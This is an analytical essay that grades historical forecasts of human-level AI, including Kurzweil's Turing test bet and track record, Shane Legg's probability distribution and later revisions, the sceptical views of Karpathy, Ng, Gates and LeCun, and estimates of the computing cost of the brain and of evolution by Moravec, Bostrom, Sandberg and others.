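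The collection includes 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers who made predictions after 2000. Based on AI Impacts' classification of Kruel's interviewees, ten of the AGI researchers and 13 of the others seem to have come from his interviews. Agreement between the collection and the interviews therefore doesn't confirm either.

People who volunteer a date also tend to give an earlier one than survey respondents do. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people and estimated that the survey dates were about a decade later. The estimate is rough. Three surveys fell within the expected range, one was two years earlier, and the other three were later by 7, 11 and 23 years. The largest gap comes from comparing Bainbridge's panel with the few people in the collection of statements who belonged to no AI-related group.

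This kind of selection effect is plausible, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates it at less than a decade, and the effect of optimists choosing to work on AI at around two decades. To correct for such effects, a careful reader in 2015 might have added ten years to the public predictions, moving 2037 to 2047. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, that correction will have made the forecast less accurate.

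### Always twenty years away

The cluster at 16 to 25 years gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A forecast in that range made in 2010 pointed to a year between 2026 and 2035, which is when many people in the field now expect human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

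If AI arrives in 2030, the 2010 forecast that it was twenty years away will have been accurate, whatever people said in 1970. But the habit of saying "twenty years" affects whether anyone in 2010 had reason to believe the forecast. If a third of forecasters say "twenty years" when AI is twenty years away, and a third also say it when AI is sixty years away, a listener learns nothing from it about which date is right. If instead 60% say it in the first case and 20% in the second, hearing it should triple the listener's odds on the nearer date.

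The data somewhat support the view that these predictions were uninformative. AI Impacts found that people who made predictions before 2000 and after 2000 expected similar waits, and that the correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait was only 0.13. If forecasters had been predicting the same fixed date, the waits should have shrunk over time. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so any shrinkage would be hard to detect.

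The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence against a forecast than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The failed predictions therefore all came from people who had given fairly near dates. Forecasters who said "a century" in 1960 could not be among them, however badly they had reasoned.

The predicted dates in a collection like this can also move later over time even if no individual changes their forecast. One person may predict in 1980 that general AI will arrive in 2000 and keep to that date, while a newcomer in 2010 predicts 2030. Checking whether someone keeps postponing their date requires asking the same person again. Kurzweil and Legg, the two best-known forecasters of the period, both kept to their dates.

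### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, using the term for a transformation of human life by vastly superior machine intelligence. He based this date on a calculation about computer hardware.

The Turing test forecast is the more useful one because Kurzweil bet on it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wagered that no machine would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet under rules set out in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

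The test is far more demanding than Turing's five-minute version. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message in separate two-hour sessions, for a total of 24 hours. The prediction market page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes these terms and states that only a test arranged by the foundation can decide the bet.

In June 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed to have won his bet, but he told people that he had not, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). He found the program lacking and posted a transcript of his conversation with it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a genuine pass.

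Jones and Bergen's results from 2025 are much stronger than Eugene Goostman's, but they don't settle the bet either. The longest conversations in that line of research lasted 15 minutes (UC San Diego, *AI can seem more human than real humans*), while each of Kapor and Kurzweil's judges would have two hours. In October 2025 the bet was still open, and 525 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 85% chance of a pass before 2030 in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil is clearly the favourite, although a model that can talk well for 15 minutes may still lose track of what it said earlier in a two-hour interview.

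If five-minute conversations count, a machine passed the Turing test in 2025, four years before the date Ray Kurzweil predicted. This is surprising given his reputation for wild optimism, since most of his other predicted dates were too early.

### Kurzweil's track record

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in enough detail to be graded. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the description into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people marked them for Armstrong directly, and a second group worked through the volunteering website Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions.

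| Judges | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil gave himself much higher marks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 of them "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, for a total of 102, or 94%.

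Part of the gap depends on what counts as one prediction. The book said that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong listed this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Forecasters can raise their scores by adding safe remarks like the second. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so a single error about hardware can produce several failures. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster, since a random guesser would almost never get such specific claims right, but that he was very poor at assessing himself.

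The 2019 results were worse. About half the judgements were an outright "false", and the volunteers were unanimous on five predictions, all of which they judged false. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. Two of his misses came true within months, but this is little evidence of foresight, because it happened when the pandemic moved most meetings and teaching online.

Many of Kurzweil's errors were about timing. One could correct for this by adding ten years to his dates or by doubling the time he allowed. Applied in 1999 to his date of 2029 for the Turing test, these corrections would have given 2039 and 2059. Both would have been far too late for the five-minute version of the test, and they may well prove too late for the two-hour version. Discounting his date for AI because he had been wrong about virtual reality was reasonable, but it turned out badly.

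The explanation may be that Kurzweil was better at predicting software than physical things. A 2020 commenter on the audit wrote that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips, but that speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had arrived roughly as he described. Most of these had become good only in the previous few years. The commenter also thought few people in 1999 would have taken seriously the forecast that large neural networks would be in wide use by 2019.

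Kurzweil was less accurate about how human-level AI would be developed. He told Kapor that reverse-engineering the brain would let programs think like people, and in his book he expected brain scans to supply designs for artificial neural networks. Engineers did develop the networks, but they trained them on text and did not copy their wiring from scans. His predicted date did not depend much on this detail because he based it on a trend in computing.

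It is hard to tell how uncertain he was, because "by 2029" doesn't include a probability. His bet shows only that he thought a pass was likely enough to risk his money.

Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity may prove to be his most pessimistic. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never explains why the advances he expects in the early 2030s would not already transform the world. Patel and Kokotajlo make much the same assumption, that machines able to do research would speed everything up at once. If they are right, Kurzweil's gap of sixteen years between a machine that can converse like a person and the singularity is far too long.

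### Shane Legg's distribution

Legg gave his forecast as a spread of probabilities, which makes it easier to grade. At the end of 2009, a year before he helped found DeepMind, he was studying neuroscience and machine learning at University College London. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his average was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

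Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, objected in the comments that the range was too narrow. He argued that other people with similar knowledge would give very different dates, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg replied that few people followed all of theoretical neuroscience, AGI and trends in computing, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him. He conceded that he had probably biased the result by his choice of whom to ask. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that he hoped Tenenbaum was right, but that cognitive science was unlikely to help much in building AGI.

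Shulman had the stronger argument about uncertainty, and Legg seems to have come to accept it. In a 2011 interview with Kruel, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His central date was still 2028, as in the 2009 post. But if the probability is spread evenly between the dates he gave, the chance of arrival after 2036 is about one in three, up from about one in twenty in 2009.

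In December 2011 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its average at 2028. That curve implies a probability of about 50% by the end of 2026, and the answers he gave Kruel imply 42%. Both figures are well above the 14% implied by the median dates of Kruel's interviewees, and above every group estimate from the surveys before 2016.

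If human-level AI is still absent at the end of 2026, Legg's 42% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for those median dates. If AI has met the definition by then, the scores will be 0.34 and 0.74. If it arrives in 2028, it will match the 50% date Legg gave seventeen years earlier.

Legg's shorter-range predictions came true a little late. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and the American machine Frontier did so in 2022. In 2011 he also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By 2019 separate programs had learned versions of each ability. In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It had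 no hearing but was close to what he had described, about two and a half years after his deadline.

Legg was unusually accurate about how AI would advance. He thought that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the field still lacked a method that did the work of the brain's cortex, which learns layers of increasingly abstract patterns. He guessed that deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, or one of several related methods would do this within ten years. He also noted that graphics cards could train such networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. He wrote this nearly three years before the ImageNet winners trained their network on graphics cards.

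Deep belief networks soon went out of fashion, but the leading systems of 2026 use many-layered networks trained on graphics cards. Developers also train those systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Legg had defended that method against people who told him it had nothing to do with AGI. His low opinion of cognitive science, which Müller and Bostrom's respondents favoured most, also looks justified.

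Shane Legg told Alexander Kruel that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a wide range of games from raw images and apply what it learned in one game to another. He did not foresee the importance of text. AI learned to write programs and prove theorems without first learning games in this way.

Legg still holds to 2028, but he is now more precise about what he expects by then. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives a 50% chance by that year to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. A critic could say he has kept the date by applying it to the easier of two targets. The order of these two stages also looks doubtful, since AI was proving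 famous theorems while people still argued about whether it could do an ordinary office job.

In 2009 Legg predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny that it had. He may well be right, but he could also use this prediction to defend his forecast if 2028 passes and most people think AGI hasn't arrived.

### Dates that came too soon

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made his boldest forecast around 2001, when he guessed on the institute's website that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. No such AI existed by any of those dates, and Yudkowsky later disowned his writing from that time. After the forecast, he generally avoided naming a year and wrote about what would happen once AI reached a certain level.

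In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky divided believers in a singularity into three schools. One, which he associated with Kurzweil, held that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when advances will arrive. Another held that nobody can predict what happens after machines become smarter than people. The third, to which Yudkowsky belonged, expected an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement to an AI makes it better at improving itself, until progress becomes extremely fast.

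A later forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, judged that smooth acceleration had described events better than a sudden explosion. Most of the evidence up to 2026 supports this view, since AI improved steadily as companies spent more on computing. But the post was written before AI was doing much AI research. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is consistent with either the early part of a feedback loop or a modest, permanent boost to productivity.

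Ben Goertzel, who organised the 2009 conference survey with two colleagues, gave a talk in 2006 called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity*, with the condition "if we really, really try". There was no singularity by 2016. Goertzel could reply that nobody had really tried, because AGI research in those years had very little money, but a condition that loose would have excused almost any outcome. Very large spending began at about the time of his deadline, and after ten years of it AI was proving famous theorems. That makes the forecast look better than a plain miss, but the money went into large neural networks, while Goertzel's own projects combined many different components into one design.

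J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, predicted in 2011 that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, as quoted by Armstrong and Sotala. This had not happened by 2021, so the forecast failed, but Hall may not have been far off. If AI starts replacing scientists in 2028, his forecast will have been seven years too early. The most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose median forecast for most professions was 2050, may prove to have been too late by much more.

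A dated prediction can also be hard to check because it doesn't clearly define the event. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote of an "Omega point" around 2040. Armstrong and Sotala remark that a reader has to study his paper closely to find out what would count as one.

### Sceptics who built the technology

On 22 October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a blog post titled *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. He discussed a photograph in which Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on a scale while a man weighs himself, and the people around them laugh. To get the joke, a program would have to recognise the scale, know that a foot adds weight, work out that the man can't see Obama, and understand that people are sensitive about their weight. Karpathy could barely imagine a program that did all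 this. He suspected it would need a body and years of experience of the world.

Karpathy wrote the post just after the ImageNet result, which he understood far better than most people. A little over ten years later, in March 2023, OpenAI, where he had been a founding member in 2015, showed GPT-4 explaining a visual joke about a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in it. The model had no body. Karpathy gave no date, so his forecast can't strictly be called wrong, and ten years may feel like a long way off to a doctoral student. But he was wrong about how machines would get there, because text and pictures from the internet turned out to contain enough of the experience he thought a machine would have to get for itself.

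Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's main neural network project, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies a very distant date but doesn't give one. In November 2016 he made a prediction that is easier to check, writing in *Harvard Business Review* that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future.

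Ng's one-second rule was a sensible guide to the next two or three years. It covered recognising a face or transcribing a word and left out writing an essay. But it was far too cautious as a guide to the next ten years. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. Ng had not said that AI would stop at one second, but a manager who planned around his rule would have badly underestimated what AI could do by then.

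Bill Gates came closer than most sceptics to naming a year. In June 2016 he said that human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil thought, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was then 13 years away, so Gates's forecast amounted to 2081 or later, twenty years after the combined forecast that Grace and colleagues collected in the same months. If AI matches people at all cognitive work by 2030, Gates will have been wrong by half a century, though he has a better chance of being right if he also meant every kind of physical work.

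In March 2016, after AlphaGo's victory, Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun, wrote that the field was still missing the main ingredient of true AI. He compared intelligence to a cake and said researchers knew how to make the icing (learning from labelled examples) and the cherry (learning from rewards), but not the cake itself (unsupervised learning, or learning how the world works without labels or rewards).

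LeCun gave no date, but he was largely right about the method. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no labels. A working version of this approach appeared about two years after his prediction, when OpenAI released the first of its GPT models in June 2018. LeCun has since argued that language models cannot lead to human-level AI, so he does not accept that they are what he had in mind.

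## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Kurzweil and several other forecasters predicted that AI would arrive when computers with the processing power of a human brain became affordable. To find the year, they estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and projected how fast the price of computing would fall.

This gives a date when the hardware becomes affordable, which depends on who is paying. To turn that date into one for human-level AI, the forecaster also has to say where the software will come from.

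### Estimating the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because vision programs for robots do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

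He checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But better software soon made the comparison look arbitrary. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a mobile phone program, won a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. The same reasoning, if applied to the phone, would put the whole brain at about 10^10 instructions a second.

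In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power at roughly 10^17 operations per second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain often uses many neurons to send one message. He used Moravec's figure of 10^14 as his low estimate. Kurzweil's figure, quoted in Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), was 10^16.

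Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a working copy. The computing power required depends on how much detail the copy needs. Treating neurons as fairly simple units that fire takes about 10^18 operations a second. Modelling the electrical currents in each part of each neuron takes 10^22, and adding the chemistry inside the cells takes 10^25. Most experts at a workshop they held in 2007 thought the right level of detail lay somewhere in this range. Estimates they collected from other writers ran from about 10^12 to 10^28.

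| Forecast | Operations a second | Budget | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, low estimate | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–08 |
| Bostrom, high estimate | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–24 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2020 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10^18 | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | $1 million | 2033 or 2068 |

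Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates for each level because supercomputers were improving faster than ordinary machines. The earlier dates look about seven years too early by the pair's own figures. For those dates, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that $1 million bought 10^15 operations a second in 2008, but the machine they cited for that speed cost about $100 million.

### From an estimate to a date

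If $1,000 bought 10^8 operations a second in 1998, roughly the speed of a personal computer at the time, then matching a brain that does 10^14 requires a millionfold improvement, or about 20 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, that takes 30 years, so a $1,000 computer would match the brain's speed in 2028. If the brain does a thousand times more, or 10^17 operations a second, the computer needs another ten doublings and the date moves to 2043.

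| Operations a second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
| 10^14 | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |
| 10^17 | 2028 | 2043 | 2058 |

A thousandfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only 10 to 20 years, so people with vastly different estimates could still give dates within a generation of one another. The price trend matters at least as much. With the 10^17 estimate, the date is 30 years later if computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead of every year.

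The assumed budget can affect a forecast more than the estimate of the brain's computing power, as Moravec's forecasts show. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations a second and thought a project on the scale of Apollo could build such a computer in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s he expected 10^13 operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he expected 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. His brain estimate had risen a hundredfold, which requires about 7 more doublings of computing power per dollar. His budget had fallen by a factor of a few million, which requires more than 20. Most of the delay from 1984 to 2030 therefore came from assuming a smaller budget.

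Kurzweil used a further calculation to reach his 2045 date for the singularity. According to AI Impacts, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 operations a second by the early 2030s, when the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then perform at least 10^26 operations a second, his figure for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations a second. That requires computing power per dollar to grow a billionfold in about fifteen years, or double every six months, much faster than any trend Moravec or Bostrom used.

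### What happened to hardware

Supercomputers reached the speeds Bostrom forecast on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, and another IBM machine, Summit, passed 10^17 in 2018. The emulation roadmap's earlier date, for a $1 million machine capable of 10^18, was much too optimistic. Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test, cost about $600 million.

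Computers reached Moravec's 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 in about 2020, on a generous count. That September Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 3080, for $699. It did about 30 trillion operations a second in standard arithmetic, and up to about 120 trillion in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. That is between 4 × 10^13 and 1.7 × 10^14 per $1,000, without counting the price of the rest of the computer. But Moravec thought a brain-scale machine also needed 100 terabytes of memory, and the card had 10 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth as much. Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 operations a second for $1,000 by the same year was too high by a factor of about 60, even using the higher figure for the card.

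Computing prices had fallen more slowly than either man projected. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate in 2008 over whether graphics cards already offered a billion operations a second for about 20 cents. If they did, $1,000 bought 5 × 10^12 operations a second that year, and the figure for standard arithmetic rose only about ninefold by 2020, doubling roughly every four years. Moravec's date held up because AI researchers got a large one-off gain by switching from ordinary processors to graphics cards. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* warns that custom hardware can cause this kind of error, making dates based on general-purpose computers too late.

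### Budgets and training runs

A brain-based estimate covers the computing needed to run a finished mind. Machine learning also requires training, in which the network learns from examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The $1,000 computer in Moravec's forecast, which would match his estimate of the brain's power, would have needed about 32 years to do that.

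Moravec anticipated part of this. He expected large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to learn from big sets of examples and then copy the results into many robots. A computer that powerful could train GPT-3 in only twelve days. Yet he based his date on the $1,000 computer, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial person when real people were so cheap. His own point about copying undermines this argument, because a training run that can serve millions of customers can be worth far more than $20 million.

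Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and everyone else was fired. Moravec replied with a rough model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each would have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do the necessary trial and error. He added that "Microsoft or someone else" might speed up the work somewhat by giving its researchers much more computing power. Two decades later, Microsoft paid for the supercomputers that OpenAI used.

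The model wrongly assumed that the total budget would stay fixed. According to Epoch AI data reported by Astral Codex Ten, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, or about 600-fold over five years, through a combination of cheaper hardware, higher spending and longer runs. Falling prices alone would have produced a 32-fold increase over five years if they had halved every year, as in Moravec's most optimistic trend.

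The brain-based forecasts left out training, which made their dates too early, and the rise in spending, which made them too late. These errors partly cancelled out by chance. A forecaster in 1998 who allowed for training but kept the $1,000 budget would have given a date for human-level AI decades later than Moravec's.

### Where the software came from

Several of these forecasters expected the software to come from studying the brain. Kurzweil planned to get it by reverse-engineering the brain, and Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) gives 2029 as his date for most of that work. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for engineers to use the same principles.

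The ImageNet result came in 2012, so Bostrom was right about the year, but he was wrong to expect that neuroscience would supply the method. The winning network used backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust each connection. In 1998 Bostrom had called backpropagation biologically unrealistic and said that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. He thought a more brain-like learning rule might do better. The ImageNet network had about 650,000 artificial neurons, and later ones were far larger.

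One of his arguments from neuroscience has held up better. He thought human intelligence did not depend on a vast amount of inherited wiring that engineers would have to copy piece by piece, because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to be a fairly general learning device. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. If one kind of tissue can learn very different tasks, engineers might need only a few learning rules. Artificial neural networks have since used much the same methods to learn to handle pictures, speech, text and computer code.

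Whole brain emulation has progressed much more slowly. Researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and a wiring diagram is only part of what an emulation needs. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging the 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million, and that having people correct the computer's tracing of the connections would cost another $7–21 billion. Mapping the brain was by then a larger obstacle than hardware, which would cost $1 million by 2023 for a mouse emulation at the level of firing neurons, on the slower of the 2008 roadmap's price trends.

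In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to include these obstacles. He simulated 100,000 possible futures, each with random values for the detail required, the budget (from $1 million to $1 billion), the price of computing, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived once the computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Of the futures in which it arrived, 50% had it by 2064 and only 2.4% before 2040.

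- Hardware was the last requirement in 56% of the runs.
- Neuroscience was the last in 35%.
- Scanning was the last in 8%.

With a different set of historical prices, the share for hardware fell to 32%. This sensitivity to the choice of prices supports Sandberg's warning that the model mostly combined his own guesses. It is too early to judge his forecast for emulation, but that forecast would probably have been much too late as a guide to human-level AI in general. The 2008 roadmap recognised that human-level AI might arrive before emulation, and this now looks very likely.

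### Whether cheap computing is enough

If hardware alone produced intelligence, the supercomputers of 2005 should have been intelligent. Critics had long argued that AI was held back mainly by a lack of ideas. In the 1970s John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

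Hanson made a more specific objection to Moravec's argument that AI improved as fast as researchers' computers did. Moravec's examples were chess, image analysis, and recognising speech and handwriting. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because computing power limited progress there, and had worked instead on problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew. Faster computers might not help with those problems, so Moravec's examples could not support a conclusion about AI as a whole.

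Moravec answered that cheap computing makes known methods start to work. He pointed out that AI researchers had been stuck with machines doing about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful. Chess was an exception, because companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved throughout those decades. Programs for reading printed text also improved with faster machines. On machines doing 10 million instructions a second, they relied on hand-written descriptions of the parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples began to appear on machines doing more than 100 million.

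The growth of neural networks after 2012 mostly supports Moravec. Researchers had known about backpropagation since the 1980s, and the ImageNet winners trained their network in less than a week on two consumer graphics cards. Bostrom had good reason to think the method impractical in 1998, but it became the basis of the field once computing was cheap enough.

Hanson was also partly right that knowledge was a bottleneck, because the network needed more than a million labelled photographs, and later models needed much of the text on the internet. But people did not have to write that knowledge into the program by hand, as the researchers Hanson described had expected, because a large enough network could learn it from examples. Moravec had said that intuition would take enormous amounts of both computing power and accumulated knowledge. McCarthy's Einsteins mattered too, since better methods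 kept reducing the computing needed for a given result, but those methods came as computing power rose and often depended on it.

### A real cause, but a doubtful threshold

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power contained two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that more computing power leads to more capable AI, and the second is that human-level AI arrives at about the time computers match the brain's computing power.

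There is good evidence for the claim about computing power. If it is true, larger training runs should produce better systems in a fairly regular way, even without a new theory of intelligence. Astral Codex Ten reports that this pattern has mostly held, and attributes the improvement since 2020 largely to the construction of giant data centres. The pattern is unlikely to be luck, because it has continued as the amount of computing has risen.

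Moravec was also mostly right about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computing power would slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Theorem proving did come before housework. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 got that order wrong, although they knew far more about current methods. Moravec was less accurate about social interaction, since machines could pass for people in short conversations before they could reliably fold laundry.

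The claim about matching the brain has much weaker support. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10^16, or about 53 doublings, so the predicted date could fall almost anywhere within a century. Moravec used the same basic method for 25 years, and his predicted date moved by more than 40 years in that time. Nothing special happened when supercomputers passed 10^14. The phone that played chess like a grandmaster also shows that the computing power needed for an ability depends heavily on the program.

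Comparisons across many separate tasks would better test whether the brain's computing power is useful for forecasting AI. If it is, programs should tend to match people at seeing, hearing or planning when they use about as much computing as the parts of the brain that do those things. If some programs succeed with a thousand times less and others need a thousand times more, the brain's computing power is useless for setting dates. Moravec had one such comparison, the retina, and one loose check, chess. These justified expecting large advances from cheaper computing, but not favouring the 2020s over the 2000s or the 2050s, so if human-level AI arrives around 2030, his date will have been right in large part by luck.

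Bostrom seems to have recognised that estimates of the brain's computing power were little help in predicting when superintelligence would arrive. His 1998 paper outlined a case for superintelligence by about 2033. In a postscript of March 2008, more than two years after supercomputers had passed his lower estimate for the brain, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

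## Forecasts from the computing cost of evolution

An evolution-based estimate counts the computing needed to find a mind, not to run one, by adding up what animals' nervous systems did while natural selection was producing human intelligence. The total is enormous, so evolution sounds like an argument for distant dates. But people have used it to support three quite different claims:

- Engineers can build human-level AI, because a blind process produced human intelligence.
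- Repeating evolution's search on computers would work, so its cost is an upper limit on the computing needed.
- That search is out of reach for a century or more.

The claim about a century covers only one method of building AI, so it is a forecast about AI in general only if no other method needs less computing.

### A blind process that worked

By 1976 Moravec was arguing that engineers could match evolution. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought brains did the same for intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in steps: evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI "before long".

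*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two arguments from evolution. The first treats evolution's success as a sign that creating intelligence is not extremely hard, so clever engineers should be able to do it. But evolution's success is not evidence of how clever engineers are, and anyone confident enough in them would not need the comparison. The second argument is that engineers could run a program that imitates natural selection, copying and varying candidate minds and keeping the best, until one is as intelligent as a person. This takes less ingenuity but a great deal of computing, which people can try to estimate.

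### Counting evolution's operations

Shulman and Bostrom counted only nervous systems, since engineers with electric power do not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They used these figures:

- About 10^19 insects are alive at any time.
- If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, insects have 10^24 neurons between them. This is deliberately high, because most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10^25.
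- Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model. A model that treats groups of neurons together might need a thousand times fewer, and a highly detailed one about ten million times more.
- Fitting a billion years of evolution into a one-year run means simulating it a billion times faster than it happened.

With the simple model, the computer would have to do 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations a second for a year. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, did 10^16. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, which gives the waits in this table:

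| Model of a neuron | Operations a second per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Wait from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 | 10^34 | 121 years |
| Very simple | 10^3 | 10^37 | 141 years |
| Electrically realistic | 10^6 | 10^40 | 161 years |
| Highly detailed | 10^10 | 10^44 | 188 years |

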